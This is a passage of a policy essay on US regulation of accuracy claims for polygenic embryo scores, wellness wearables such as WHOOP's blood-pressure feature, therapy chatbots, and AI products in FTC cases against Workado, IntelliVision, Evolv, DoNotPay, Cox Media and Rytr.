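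The size of the benefit is easy to misunderstand because a seller could truthfully advertise it as either a relative or an absolute reduction in risk. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and choosing the embryo with the lowest score cuts the risk by 40 percent. The child's risk falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and 250 couples would have to use the test to prevent one case.

The estimate of a 40 percent reduction would need evidence from siblings, because parents are choosing between sibling embryos. Most association studies compare unrelated people, who differ in upbringing as well as genes. For a trait such as educational attainment, part of the score's predictive power among unrelated people may come from the kind of family they grew up in. Two embryos from the same couple would share that family, so the score would be less accurate at predicting differences between them. Siblings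 also differ less genetically than unrelated people do, so parents have less genetic variation to choose from.

A company can test an embryo score for Alzheimer's disease without waiting sixty years to see which embryos develop it. It can take pairs of adult siblings with known medical histories and check how often the one with the higher score became ill. That would be a reasonable test of clinical validity, provided the siblings came from the same populations as the customers.

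The FDA's 2017 conditions for consumer health-risk reports could not easily provide such a check, because the agency wrote them for reports on a few variants, each with its own laboratory samples and published link to the disease. Under that approach, a company with a score built from 5,000 variants would need 5,000 accuracy studies, which would still not show whether the total score predicted anything. The score needs to be validated as a whole, in each population that will use it.

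Park and Cohen argued that the FDA should treat polygenic scores consistently whatever product they appear in, match its requirements to the risk, and borrow from its approach to AI, since a score's weights change as new studies appear. They expected the existing device system to serve as a stopgap for the uses with the greatest clinical impact. The Texas ruling weakened that stopgap. When the same laboratory designs a score and calculates it for embryos on a fertility clinic's order, its work closely matches the court's description of a professional service.

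Software companies that only calculate scores also face somewhat looser FDA guidance. Certain programs that help doctors reach their own decisions are exempt from device regulation under US law. The FDA's guidance used to deny this exemption to software that produces a risk probability or risk score, but the agency has deleted that language, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. The change does not directly help companies that send scores to consumers, since the exemption is for tools that support health professionals.

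Advertising law still applies to all these sellers. "World's most advanced" might pass as puffery, but a promise to reduce more risks is an objective claim, and the FTC could ask what evidence the company had when it made that promise.

### The wellness exclusion

In December 2016 Congress removed some health software from the definition of a device. The exclusion covers software that its maker intends "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA also chooses not to regulate other products, both equipment and software, that it considers low-risk and that have only a "general wellness" purpose. The FDA can reverse that policy, but changing the exclusion would require Congress to amend the law.

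FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) lists claims on each side of the line. Imagine an app that guides users through breathing exercises and asks about their worries. Its seller could advertise it in either of two ways:

- "Helps you manage stress." This is a wellness claim. The seller can launch the app without contacting the FDA.
- "Helps treat an anxiety disorder." This is a medical claim. The app is a device, and its seller may need to show the FDA evidence before launching it.

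Both versions could run the same code and reach the same users. The FDA also accepts wording in between, such as a claim that an app tracks sleep, work and exercise, "which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". Sellers may mention a chronic disease in this way if experts generally accept that healthy habits affect it.

A sensible rule would encourage some of this rewording. In *POM Wonderful*, Judge Srinivasan told a company without a clinical trial to make a smaller claim, and a seller who replaces "treats anxiety" with "manages stress" is following that advice. An anxious buyer may still take the smaller claim to mean the larger one. The FTC judges advertisements by their overall impression and could act against a misleading one, but only after the app is on sale.

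The wellness label also does not indicate whether a product works. The FDA's examples of acceptable wellness claims include improving the flow of "qi" energy, and the agency states that being covered by its wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

### WHOOP and blood pressure

WHOOP sells a wearable band that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025, its Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company told the FDA that the feature was a wellness product because it was not meant to diagnose or treat anything. The FDA disagreed in two meetings in May, and WHOOP said it would keep selling the feature.

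In a warning letter sent on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), the FDA argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller says. It had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned hypertension. The FDA also considered the design of WHOOP's feature, which showed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. It concluded that the company's disclaimers could not outweigh this, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

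The FDA also argued that the product was not low-risk. A person with hypertension who sees a falsely low estimate may feel reassured. If a doctor then gets a high reading, both may blame nerves at the clinic, and the patient may go without treatment that could prevent a stroke. High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so the patient may have no other warning.

As in the 23andMe case, the FDA's complaint was that nobody had shown the agency that WHOOP's estimates were right; it did not allege that they were wrong. The letter also exposed a weakness in the wellness claim. WHOOP advertised a new way to understand how blood pressure affects performance and well-being, but an article on its website described blood pressure's effects on sleep, recovery and performance as "not well understood or widely studied". Even accurate readings would not have established those effects.

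In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the letter aggressive. They noted that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who oversees the FDA, had told Congress less than a month earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, naming WHOOP as an example.

The FDA revised its wellness guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment (The National Law Review, 2026). Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) described the revision as a departure from the agency's earlier position on blood pressure. One of the FDA's new examples of an acceptable product is a wrist-worn device that assesses activity and recovery and reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, which closely matches WHOOP's band.

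| | FDA's position in July 2025 | FDA's position since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a blood-pressure estimate be for wellness only? | No, because the measurement is tied to diagnosing disease | Yes, if the seller makes no medical claims |
| Is it low-risk? | No, because a false reading could delay treatment | It can be, if the sensor does not pierce the skin and the technology poses no other safety risk |
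| Who checks the accuracy? | The FDA, before sale | The seller, who must have validated the values |

The seller must still establish analytical validity, but the standard is loose. The FDA accepts the manufacturer's own testing or peer-reviewed literature and sets no maximum error. Unlike companies that sell genetic health reports, these sellers do not have to publish their results.

The FDA also limits what a wellness device can tell its user. A seller may not mention a specific disease, use diagnostic thresholds, or claim that the product is "medical grade", a phrase much like the one WHOOP had used. The device may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not call a reading abnormal or name hypertension. These limits keep sellers from implying a medical use, but they also mean that a user whose estimated blood pressure is dangerously high may see only a mild suggestion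 to consult someone. In 2025 the FDA warned that a falsely reassuring reading is dangerous. That danger remains whether or not the word "hypertension" appears on the screen, and the new guidance does not address it.

The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing WHOOP's changes and the new guidance. It did not describe the changes, and it limited the decision to that version. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that the company had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the estimates against clinical readings. WHOOP may therefore have good evidence, but the FDA's decision does not indicate that the agency judged it to be good.

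### Health and therapy chatbots

The revised guidance does not address chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that developers and consumers do not always know whether an AI product falls under the wellness policy.

The FDA sorts mental health apps by purpose, and its slides give three examples (FDA, 2025). An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress is not a device. An app that gives patients with diagnosed anxiety a "Skill of the Day" to practise may be a device, but the FDA does not enforce device requirements for it. An app that provides computerized behavioral therapy for a psychiatric disorder, alongside a clinician's care, needs FDA review. According to the FDA, most mental health apps are consumer wellness products that it has not reviewed.

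In one evening, a user might ask a general chatbot for a motivational thought, then for a way to calm down, and then describe symptoms of severe depression and ask what to do. The seller wrote none of the answers in advance and may have advertised only companionship. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argues that large language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. It adds that many developers deliberately describe their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid device rules.

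The FDA is not bound by such labels. Its regulations also let it infer a product's intended use from the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, and it cited design against WHOOP. It could make the same argument about a chatbot built to deliver a structured course of psychotherapy, but the argument is harder to make about a general-purpose chatbot that many people happen to use for emotional support, because therapy may be only a small part of what it does.

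In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about therapy products that use generative AI. It had not cleared any such product for mental health by then, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). The dangers it described to the committee included missed suicidal thoughts, misread medical symptoms and users forming unhealthy attachments. It then described a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who did not want conventional therapy. RAPS reported that the advisers hesitated to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide. They were also concerned about an over-the-counter version.

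These questions concern clinical utility as much as accuracy. A chatbot could recognise depression correctly and still leave a patient worse off if she relied on it instead of seeing a therapist. Testing is difficult because the same question can produce different answers, and a company may change the underlying model after its trial. Committee members therefore emphasised monitoring performance continuously.

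On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess risk, what to examine before sale and what to monitor afterwards. The paper proposes judging a product on two scales: how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that drafts a note for a doctor would rank low on independence, while one that orders treatment itself would rank high. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports both scales but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that is not legally a device. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that patients, health care providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments.

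The two scales would suit therapy chatbots well, because a person using one alone has no clinician to catch its mistakes. But the scales apply only to medical devices, so an app marketed for company and stress relief may never be rated on them, however independently it operates and however serious its mistakes.

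## FTC cases on what AI products can do: Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv, DoNotPay and Cox Media

Device law does not cover text detectors or weapon scanners, but the FTC can act against their sellers. The agency warned AI companies about unsupported accuracy claims when it settled with CRI Genetics, and in September 2024 it announced five AI cases together as "Operation AI Comply". More cases followed under the next administration. Lawyers use the term "AI washing" for exaggerating how much AI a product contains or what the AI can do. Some of the cases concern schemes that promised easy income, while those against Workado, IntelliVision, Evolv, DoNotPay and Cox Media Group concern claims about what a product could do.

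### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, offered an online tool that estimated whether a person or a chatbot had written a piece of text and highlighted each sentence in red, orange or green. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited checks and suggested rewrites. Workado advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

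According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the tool used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students trained it on research abstracts, half by human authors and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and posted the results online. Workado took its 98.3 percent figure from the academic results and ran no tests of its own, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain-language text.

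On non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it recognised only 53.2 percent of the AI-written passages. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called 53 percent the "accuracy rate", and Chris Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". These descriptions were imprecise, because accuracy counts correct answers on both kinds of text, while the 53 percent counts only AI-written text. If half of the test passages were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model must have recognised about 96 percent of the human-written passages (the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5), whereas a coin toss would have recognised about half.

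Suppose a magazine editor uses a detector with those error rates on 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by chatbots. It flags 53 of the 100 and misses the other 47. It also flags about 38 of the 900 articles that people wrote, so about four in ten of the flagged articles are by people. A detector that was right 98.3 percent of the time on both kinds of text would have flagged 98 of the 100 and about 15 of the 900.

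Many of Workado's customers, unlike the editor, were marketers who used AI to write and wanted the result to pass as human. One advertisement promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". The FTC noted that the tool would do barely better than a coin toss for them too, since they submitted only AI-written text. Even an accurate detector might not have told them whether a search engine or a reader would recognise the text as AI-written, because a green highlight from one model is weak evidence of how others will judge it.

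Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the order 3–0 in August 2025. The company paid nothing. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and for 20 years it may not advertise how well any product detects AI-made content unless it has evidence for the claim.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough. The agency's earlier *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had listed a duty similar to the second request, which was to post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a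 claim. The final order has no such duty, although its definitions still refer to a "Public Statement" provision. Since the FTC told both groups that it was finalising the order without changes, the parties had probably dropped the duty before they signed. The duty would have let outsiders examine Workado's evidence, as the FDA's special controls let them examine 23andMe's.

### IntelliVision and "zero" bias

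IntelliVision, a California company, sells facial recognition software to manufacturers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a touch panel that people unlock with their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market, and advertised that nobody could fool it with a photo or video.

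The FTC's *Complaint* against IntelliVision describes a much smaller training set, made up of images of about 100,000 people and several software-generated variants of each image. Altered copies can help a system work in bad lighting or at unusual angles, but they add no new people. If the original images include few East African women, the larger set contains the same few women many times over.

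The evidence on IntelliVision's accuracy came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition algorithms and publishes the results. A face lock can accept a stranger, which is a false match, or reject the owner, which is a false non-match. NIST has found that many algorithms produce significantly more false matches for West African, East African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 none was among the 100 best for false non-matches. These results contradicted the company's advertising, but it continued to make its claims about bias into 2024.

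No test of any size could have established "zero" bias. Suppose a laboratory has 300 strangers from each of two ethnic groups try to open the lock, and the lock rejects them all. The true false-match rate in either group could still be about 1 percent, because a lock with that rate has roughly a 5 percent chance of rejecting 300 strangers in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A careful seller could advertise, at most, how large a difference between groups its testing has ruled out.

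IntelliVision's claim of "zero bias" was also a problem because "bias" can have several meanings. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, supported the charge but did not want anyone to think the agency had defined an unbiased system as one with equal error rates. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he noted that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions or how carefully they avoided artificial disparities in training. Because IntelliVision had not told customers which meaning it intended, it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates.

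This rule is demanding for AI sellers, who often advertise with words that have several technical meanings, such as "accuracy." A seller can avoid most of the burden by defining its terms narrowly. For example, the claim "We trained on equal numbers of men and women" requires only evidence about the training set. Many buyers would still read it as a promise about results, and the FTC would then have to argue from the advertisement's overall impression.

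The FTC finalized IntelliVision's order in January 2025 by a 5–0 vote. The company paid nothing, but it needs "competent and reliable testing" before it advertises the software's accuracy, effectiveness or lack of bias. Under the FTC's proposed terms, it must record how many different people appear in its test images and how it has altered the images, which would make it harder to confuse altered copies with different faces again. The terms also cover software that infers mood, personality or truthfulness from a face, although the FTC had not accused IntelliVision of selling any.

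### Evolv's scanners

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells Evolv Express, a walk-through security scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Schools account for half of its business, and more than 800 schools in 40 states have its scanners. The FTC sued in November 2024 over claims that the scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so that people could walk through without emptying their pockets. Evolv also claimed that schools would spend 70 percent less on labor than with metal detectors.

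In October 2022 an Evolv scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was brought into a school and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. That must be a share of the people scanned rather than of the alarms, because weapons are so rare in schools that nearly all alarms would be false even with a good scanner. At a school with 1,000 students, staff would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. The FTC alleged that laptops, binders and water bottles set off the alarm.

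With any detector that sounds an alarm above some threshold, a lower threshold finds more knives but also stops more students with water bottles. Evolv's claims about weapons and harmless items might each have been true at some setting, but a school needs both to be true at the same one. A useful test therefore has to report the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting. In 2023 Evolv offered a more sensitive setting for finding knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts, which made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

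A sports security center at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021, and Evolv advertised the resulting report as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the FTC, Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. NBC Chicago reported that Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanner performed relatively well, and withheld a 52-page one. The longer version became public only when someone released it by mistake in response to a public records request. It showed that the scanner had detected most guns but only 58 percent of knives, and had missed two micro-compact handguns on two attempts. POM Wonderful had also reported its trials selectively.

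Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is true, but it is weak evidence for the scanner, because the FTC had to judge only Evolv's claims, not whether the scanner was good enough for a school.

### The schools' right to cancel

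Evolv's contracts generally ran for several years, so a school that had lost confidence in the scanners still had to pay for them. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave some schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 a 60-day window to cancel without owing future fees. Schools could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or installed extra ones more than 45 days after the first.

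These exclusions seem to assume that such customers could judge the product for themselves. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff notice on the first morning, but much less so for missed weapons. Students might not bring any weapons during a 30-day pilot, and if the scanner misses one, the school usually never finds out. To learn the detection rate, someone has to carry known weapons through the scanner, as the testers did in Columbus.

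Only 65 customers qualified. Evolv announced that five of them had asked to cancel, giving up 24 scanners worth about $445,000 a year, and emphasised that 92 percent had chosen to stay. Many may have been satisfied, but the figure is poor evidence that the scanners were accurate. The notice told schools that the FTC considered "some of our marketing claims" misleading, but did not mention the knife or the 50 percent false alarm rate. A school that cancelled would also have had to find another way to screen students. All five that cancelled asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year.

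The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case but disagreed about whether the FTC could create this right. The agency had sued under Section 13(b), which allows only injunctions. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the agency was rewriting contracts, which Congress had allowed under Section 19 but not Section 13(b). She considered cancelling future payments close to giving the money back. She warned that the same reasoning would let the FTC undo a car buyer's purchase of an extended warranty because the dealer had lied about it.

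Ferguson thought the provision was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority but still inside it. In his *Concurring Statement* (2024) on Evolv, he reasoned that collecting fees under a contract won by deception was an ongoing violation, which an injunction could stop. Rescission, the remedy Holyoak had in mind, also returns what the customer has already paid, which the order did not do. Ferguson's distinction is sensible, although the two remedies differ little when most of a contract's price is still due. Because Evolv agreed to the order, no court has ruled on the question. If his view holds, the FTC has a useful remedy for AI products, which companies often sell by subscription, though it would not help a customer who had paid in full.

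### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay began as a service for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told subscribers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC included the company in Operation AI Comply, alleging that it had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC finalized its order in February 2025.

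Unlike in the Workado and IntelliVision cases, no published test contradicted DoNotPay's claim, but the company's lack of evidence was enough for the FTC. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that its product could substitute for a professional service.

DoNotPay could have made a fair comparison by giving the same client problems to its chatbot and to practising lawyers, and having other lawyers grade the answers without knowing who or what had written them. For some tasks it could have counted outcomes, such as how many parking tickets the authorities dropped. The full claim would have been harder to test because lawyers do so many kinds of work, and a good result on parking tickets is no evidence about a lawsuit for assault. Chatbots have improved greatly since DoNotPay made its claims, and a newer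 one might do well in such a comparison. Its seller would still have to run the comparison, or find one that others had run on the same tasks, before advertising the result.

### Cox Media's "Active Listening"

Cox Media Group, a Georgia marketing company, sold small businesses an advertising service called Active Listening. Cox told them that AI would pick out relevant conversations in real time from smart devices in people's homes and show advertisements to those people within a chosen area. Two smaller firms, MindSift of New Hampshire and 1010 Digital Works of Wisconsin, worked with Cox on the service and also advertised it.

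According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. The companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a significant markup, and the advertisements did not reliably reach the areas customers had chosen. The companies said that the people supposedly overheard had "opted in" by accepting an app's terms of service. The FTC did not accept this as consent to listening inside people's homes, and added that the service would have broken the law if it had worked as advertised.

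Accuracy testing has little to do with this case, because there was no detector to test. A small business would still have had trouble noticing the deception, since emails to a bought list also bring in a few customers. To notice it, the business would have had to compare the service with an ordinary mailing list, and it would have seen little difference.

The FTC also charged the two smaller firms with giving Cox the means to deceive its customers, because they had supplied marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) notes that this was apparently the first such charge since the agency withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing company, in December 2025. Such charges let the FTC pursue suppliers that never deal with the buyer, which is useful because AI products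 often pass through several companies.

The agency issued the final orders on 26 August 2026 and announced them the next day (Fernandez, 2026, *FTC locks Cox Media Group's fake Active Listening ad product*). Cox must pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, and the money is to go to Cox's customers. PPC Land reports that none of the three admitted wrongdoing. Because the companies agreed to pay, the FTC did not need the slow Section 19 process to recover money.

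### What "competent and reliable" evidence means

The settlements differ in what each company must have before it makes a new claim.

| Company | Requirement for future claims | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Competent and reliable evidence, which must be scientific where experts would expect it, and sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness | None |
| IntelliVision | Competent and reliable testing of the software | None |
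| Evolv | Competent and reliable evidence, considered alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence | None, though some schools could cancel |
| DoNotPay | Evidence for any claim to substitute for a professional service | $193,000 |
| Cox Media, MindSift, 1010 Digital Works | No misrepresentations about their services, voice data, consent or geographic targeting | $930,000 in total |

In the Workado and Evolv orders, competent and reliable evidence means tests or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated it objectively, using methods generally accepted in their profession as accurate. IntelliVision's order has nearly the same definition but accepts only testing. The wording sets no sample size, minimum accuracy or reference standard, and it resembles the flexible standard that the FTC applied to GeneLink's claims about its genetic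 tests. The government lost its case against Bayer because of similarly flexible wording.

The Workado order is the most informative because the FTC added a list of records the company must keep about any test it relies on. Each item corresponds to a common way of getting a misleading accuracy figure.

- Workado must document why its test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases". This would have ruled out relying on research abstracts to advertise a tool for marketing copy.
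- It must document how it kept training data out of the test data. A model can score well on passages it has already seen and fail on new ones.
- It must record how many test passages belong to each class. If people wrote 95 percent of them, a program that always answers "human" is 95 percent accurate and detects nothing.
- It must keep its confusion matrices, which are tables that count the correct and incorrect answers for each class separately. With such a table, nobody could mistake a 53 percent detection rate for overall accuracy.

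The first of these matters most. Few professionals would defend testing a product on one kind of text and selling it for another, though they may disagree about how many passages a good test needs. The first item is also the closest to the genetic cases, in which a polygenic score built from studies of Europeans predicts less well for everyone else. Requiring the company to write down its reasoning in advance also gives the FTC something more definite to argue about than the general definition.

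A genetic test seller would rarely need the "timeliness" requirement. A detector that works on one chatbot's prose may fail on its successor's, so an accuracy figure could become unsupported without any change to the product. Workado must therefore hold adequate evidence every time it repeats a claim. The FTC addressed selective reporting in the Evolv order. A company that must consider all the relevant and reliable evidence cannot base its claim on the 25-page report and ignore the 52-page one.

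The orders require less than the FDA's special controls. 23andMe may not report a variant if its test agrees with sequencing less than 99 percent of the time. Workado could lawfully sell a detector that is right 60 percent of the time, provided that it advertised 60 percent or gave no figure and did not otherwise mislead. This is because deception law concerns whether a claim matches its evidence. Deception law would also have allowed the FTC to require independent testing and publication of results. But none of these evidence standards requires independent testing, even after Evolv's experience with its "independent" report, and the companies may keep their results private until the agency asks for them.

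The FTC also benefited from other people's tests. Students had posted the figures that undermined Workado's claim, and NIST had published those that undermined IntelliVision's. Few AI products have a government benchmark like NIST's, and a seller's claims can be hard to contradict when nobody else has tested the product. The FTC can still argue, as it did against DoNotPay, that the seller has no evidence, but it usually has to open an investigation to find that out.

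### Who buys, who pays and who is harmed

DLA Piper counted 13 AI-washing cases from 2024 to May 2026, treating the three Cox complaints as one. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. Counts vary with the definition, and *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) put the number at more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's total. Both accounts agree that many cases involve business customers and that the FTC holds sellers to the same standard whoever the buyer is. Ferguson, as FTC chairman, told the Senate in April 2026 that the agency was "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception".

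Small firms buying advertising and school officials buying scanners are not much better able to check a claim before buying than someone buying a DNA test, though they spend more. A large manufacturer, by contrast, could have looked up IntelliVision's NIST results.

A larger difference from the genetic cases is who suffers when the product is wrong. A wrong DNA result usually goes to the person who bought the test, but buyers of many AI products apply the results to other people. The school bought Evolv's scanner, but a student was stabbed. The FTC noted that a detector like Workado's could lead to a false accusation against a student or the rejection of a journalist's article. The student and the journalist may never have seen the advertisement. Deception law protects these people only indirectly, by making the buyer's information more accurate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center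 had asked the FTC to find Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive. Unfairness is a separate part of Section 5 that covers substantial injury to consumers, whether or not anyone was misled. The agency replied that it uses that power when the facts warrant it, and relied only on deception.

The largest judgments in the FTC's AI cases have come from promises about earnings, not accuracy. In one of these cases, the FTC accused Ecommerce Empire Builders of selling training programs for almost $2,000, and ready-made online stores for tens of thousands of dollars, by promising buyers an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" that could earn them millions. In May 2025 the company and its owner accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and agreed to hand over assets for refunds.

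The size of these judgments reflects both what customers lost and the law. The FTC's trade rule on the sale of business opportunities requires sellers to have written evidence for their earnings claims, and the FTC can go straight to court for refunds when a company breaks a trade rule. It has no comparable rule for accuracy claims. A company that falsely promises income from AI may therefore have to repay its customers, while Workado and IntelliVision, which made unsupported claims about what their AI could detect, paid nothing.

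## The Rytr reversal, the FTC's 2026 proposal and the states

The FTC accused Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv of overstating what their AI could do. Rytr's product did roughly what the company said it would, but the FTC accused Rytr of helping its subscribers to deceive other people. The agency announced the case on the same day as the one against DoNotPay. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 settings for different kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021, one setting, "Testimonial & Review", drafted customer reviews.

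### A tool that wrote reviews

A Rytr user chose a tone, typed a product name or a few keywords, and received up to three drafts. According to the FTC, the drafts contained details the user had never supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote that the reviewer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month, and 24 of them generated more than 10,000 each.

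The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, a doctrine that courts have used for a century against companies that supply deceivers. It also charged Rytr with unfairness, arguing that fake reviews cause substantial harm that readers can't avoid because they can't tell the reviews are fake. Rytr, which had already dropped the feature, settled and accepted a ban on selling any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported action against the company and argued that the success of dishonest practices depends largely on how effective law enforcement is. Stopping one supplier is also easier than finding everyone who posts the reviews.

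The FTC finalized the order in December 2024 over two dissents. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the same theory would condemn companies that sell pencils, typewriters and word processors, since someone could use any of them to write a fake review. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court let Sony sell because it had lawful uses, even though owners could also use it to copy television programs illegally. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, added that even an inaccurate draft can help an honest reviewer. Someone whose draft says a dog shampoo reduced shedding might remember that her dog now sheds more, and write that instead. Both dissenters pointed out that the FTC had not alleged that anyone had published any of the reviews.

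In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the Rytr order aside by a vote of 2–0, with Rytr's consent. Ferguson, by then chairman, cast one of the two votes. The new commission had the same facts as in 2024 but concluded that they had never amounted to a violation. No court has ruled on either view, because Rytr settled.

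### The line between a false claim and a product people can misuse

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. A company that makes no false claim itself is still responsible for a customer's deception in at least three situations, but the FTC decided that none of them applied to Rytr.

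| Situation | Earlier example | Why the FTC thought Rytr did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| The company supplies deceptive marketing material that a seller passes on | A manufacturer gave retailers misleading list prices | Rytr wrote no deceptive marketing itself |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Punchboards that shops used for illegal lotteries | An honest customer could use the tool to draft a review |
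| The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive | A watch company licensed its trademark to a firm that used it to mislead buyers | The 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deception |

The FTC could later charge the two firms that supplied Cox Media with sales pitches for Active Listening because they were in the first situation. The reversal also did not affect the accuracy cases, because Workado and the others had made the disputed claims themselves.

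One hard case for this line is a Rytr subscriber who generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, about 1,260 a day. Even if the tool returned three drafts for every request, that is more than 400 requests a day. Rytr had made no false statement to this subscriber, and the tool had honest uses, so only the third situation could apply. Nobody has honest opinions about thousands of handbags and watches a week, so anyone at Rytr who looked at the account would have had good reason to suspect fraud.

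A narrower case over that account might therefore have met the FTC's present standard if the agency could show that Rytr had seen the figures and kept serving the subscriber, and had some evidence that the reviews were for publication. Investigators had the text of some drafts and could have searched for them online. The 2024 case was weak because the FTC alleged neither knowledge nor publication, yet banned the feature for every customer, including honest ones.

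The present standard also has a weakness in the words "reason to know", because a software company can avoid learning what its customers do by not reading its records. The rule favors companies that never check unless courts treat something like 1,260 reviews a day as reason enough to look.

The remaining route is to pursue whoever publishes the reviews. A 2024 FTC rule prohibits fake reviews, and Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reports that the agency sent companies letters reminding them of it. But a subscriber who posts under thousands of invented names is much harder to find than the company that sells the subscription.

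### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply existing law and does not create new duties by itself. President Trump had ordered this one in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, he gave the FTC 90 days to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed the deadline by about 16 weeks.

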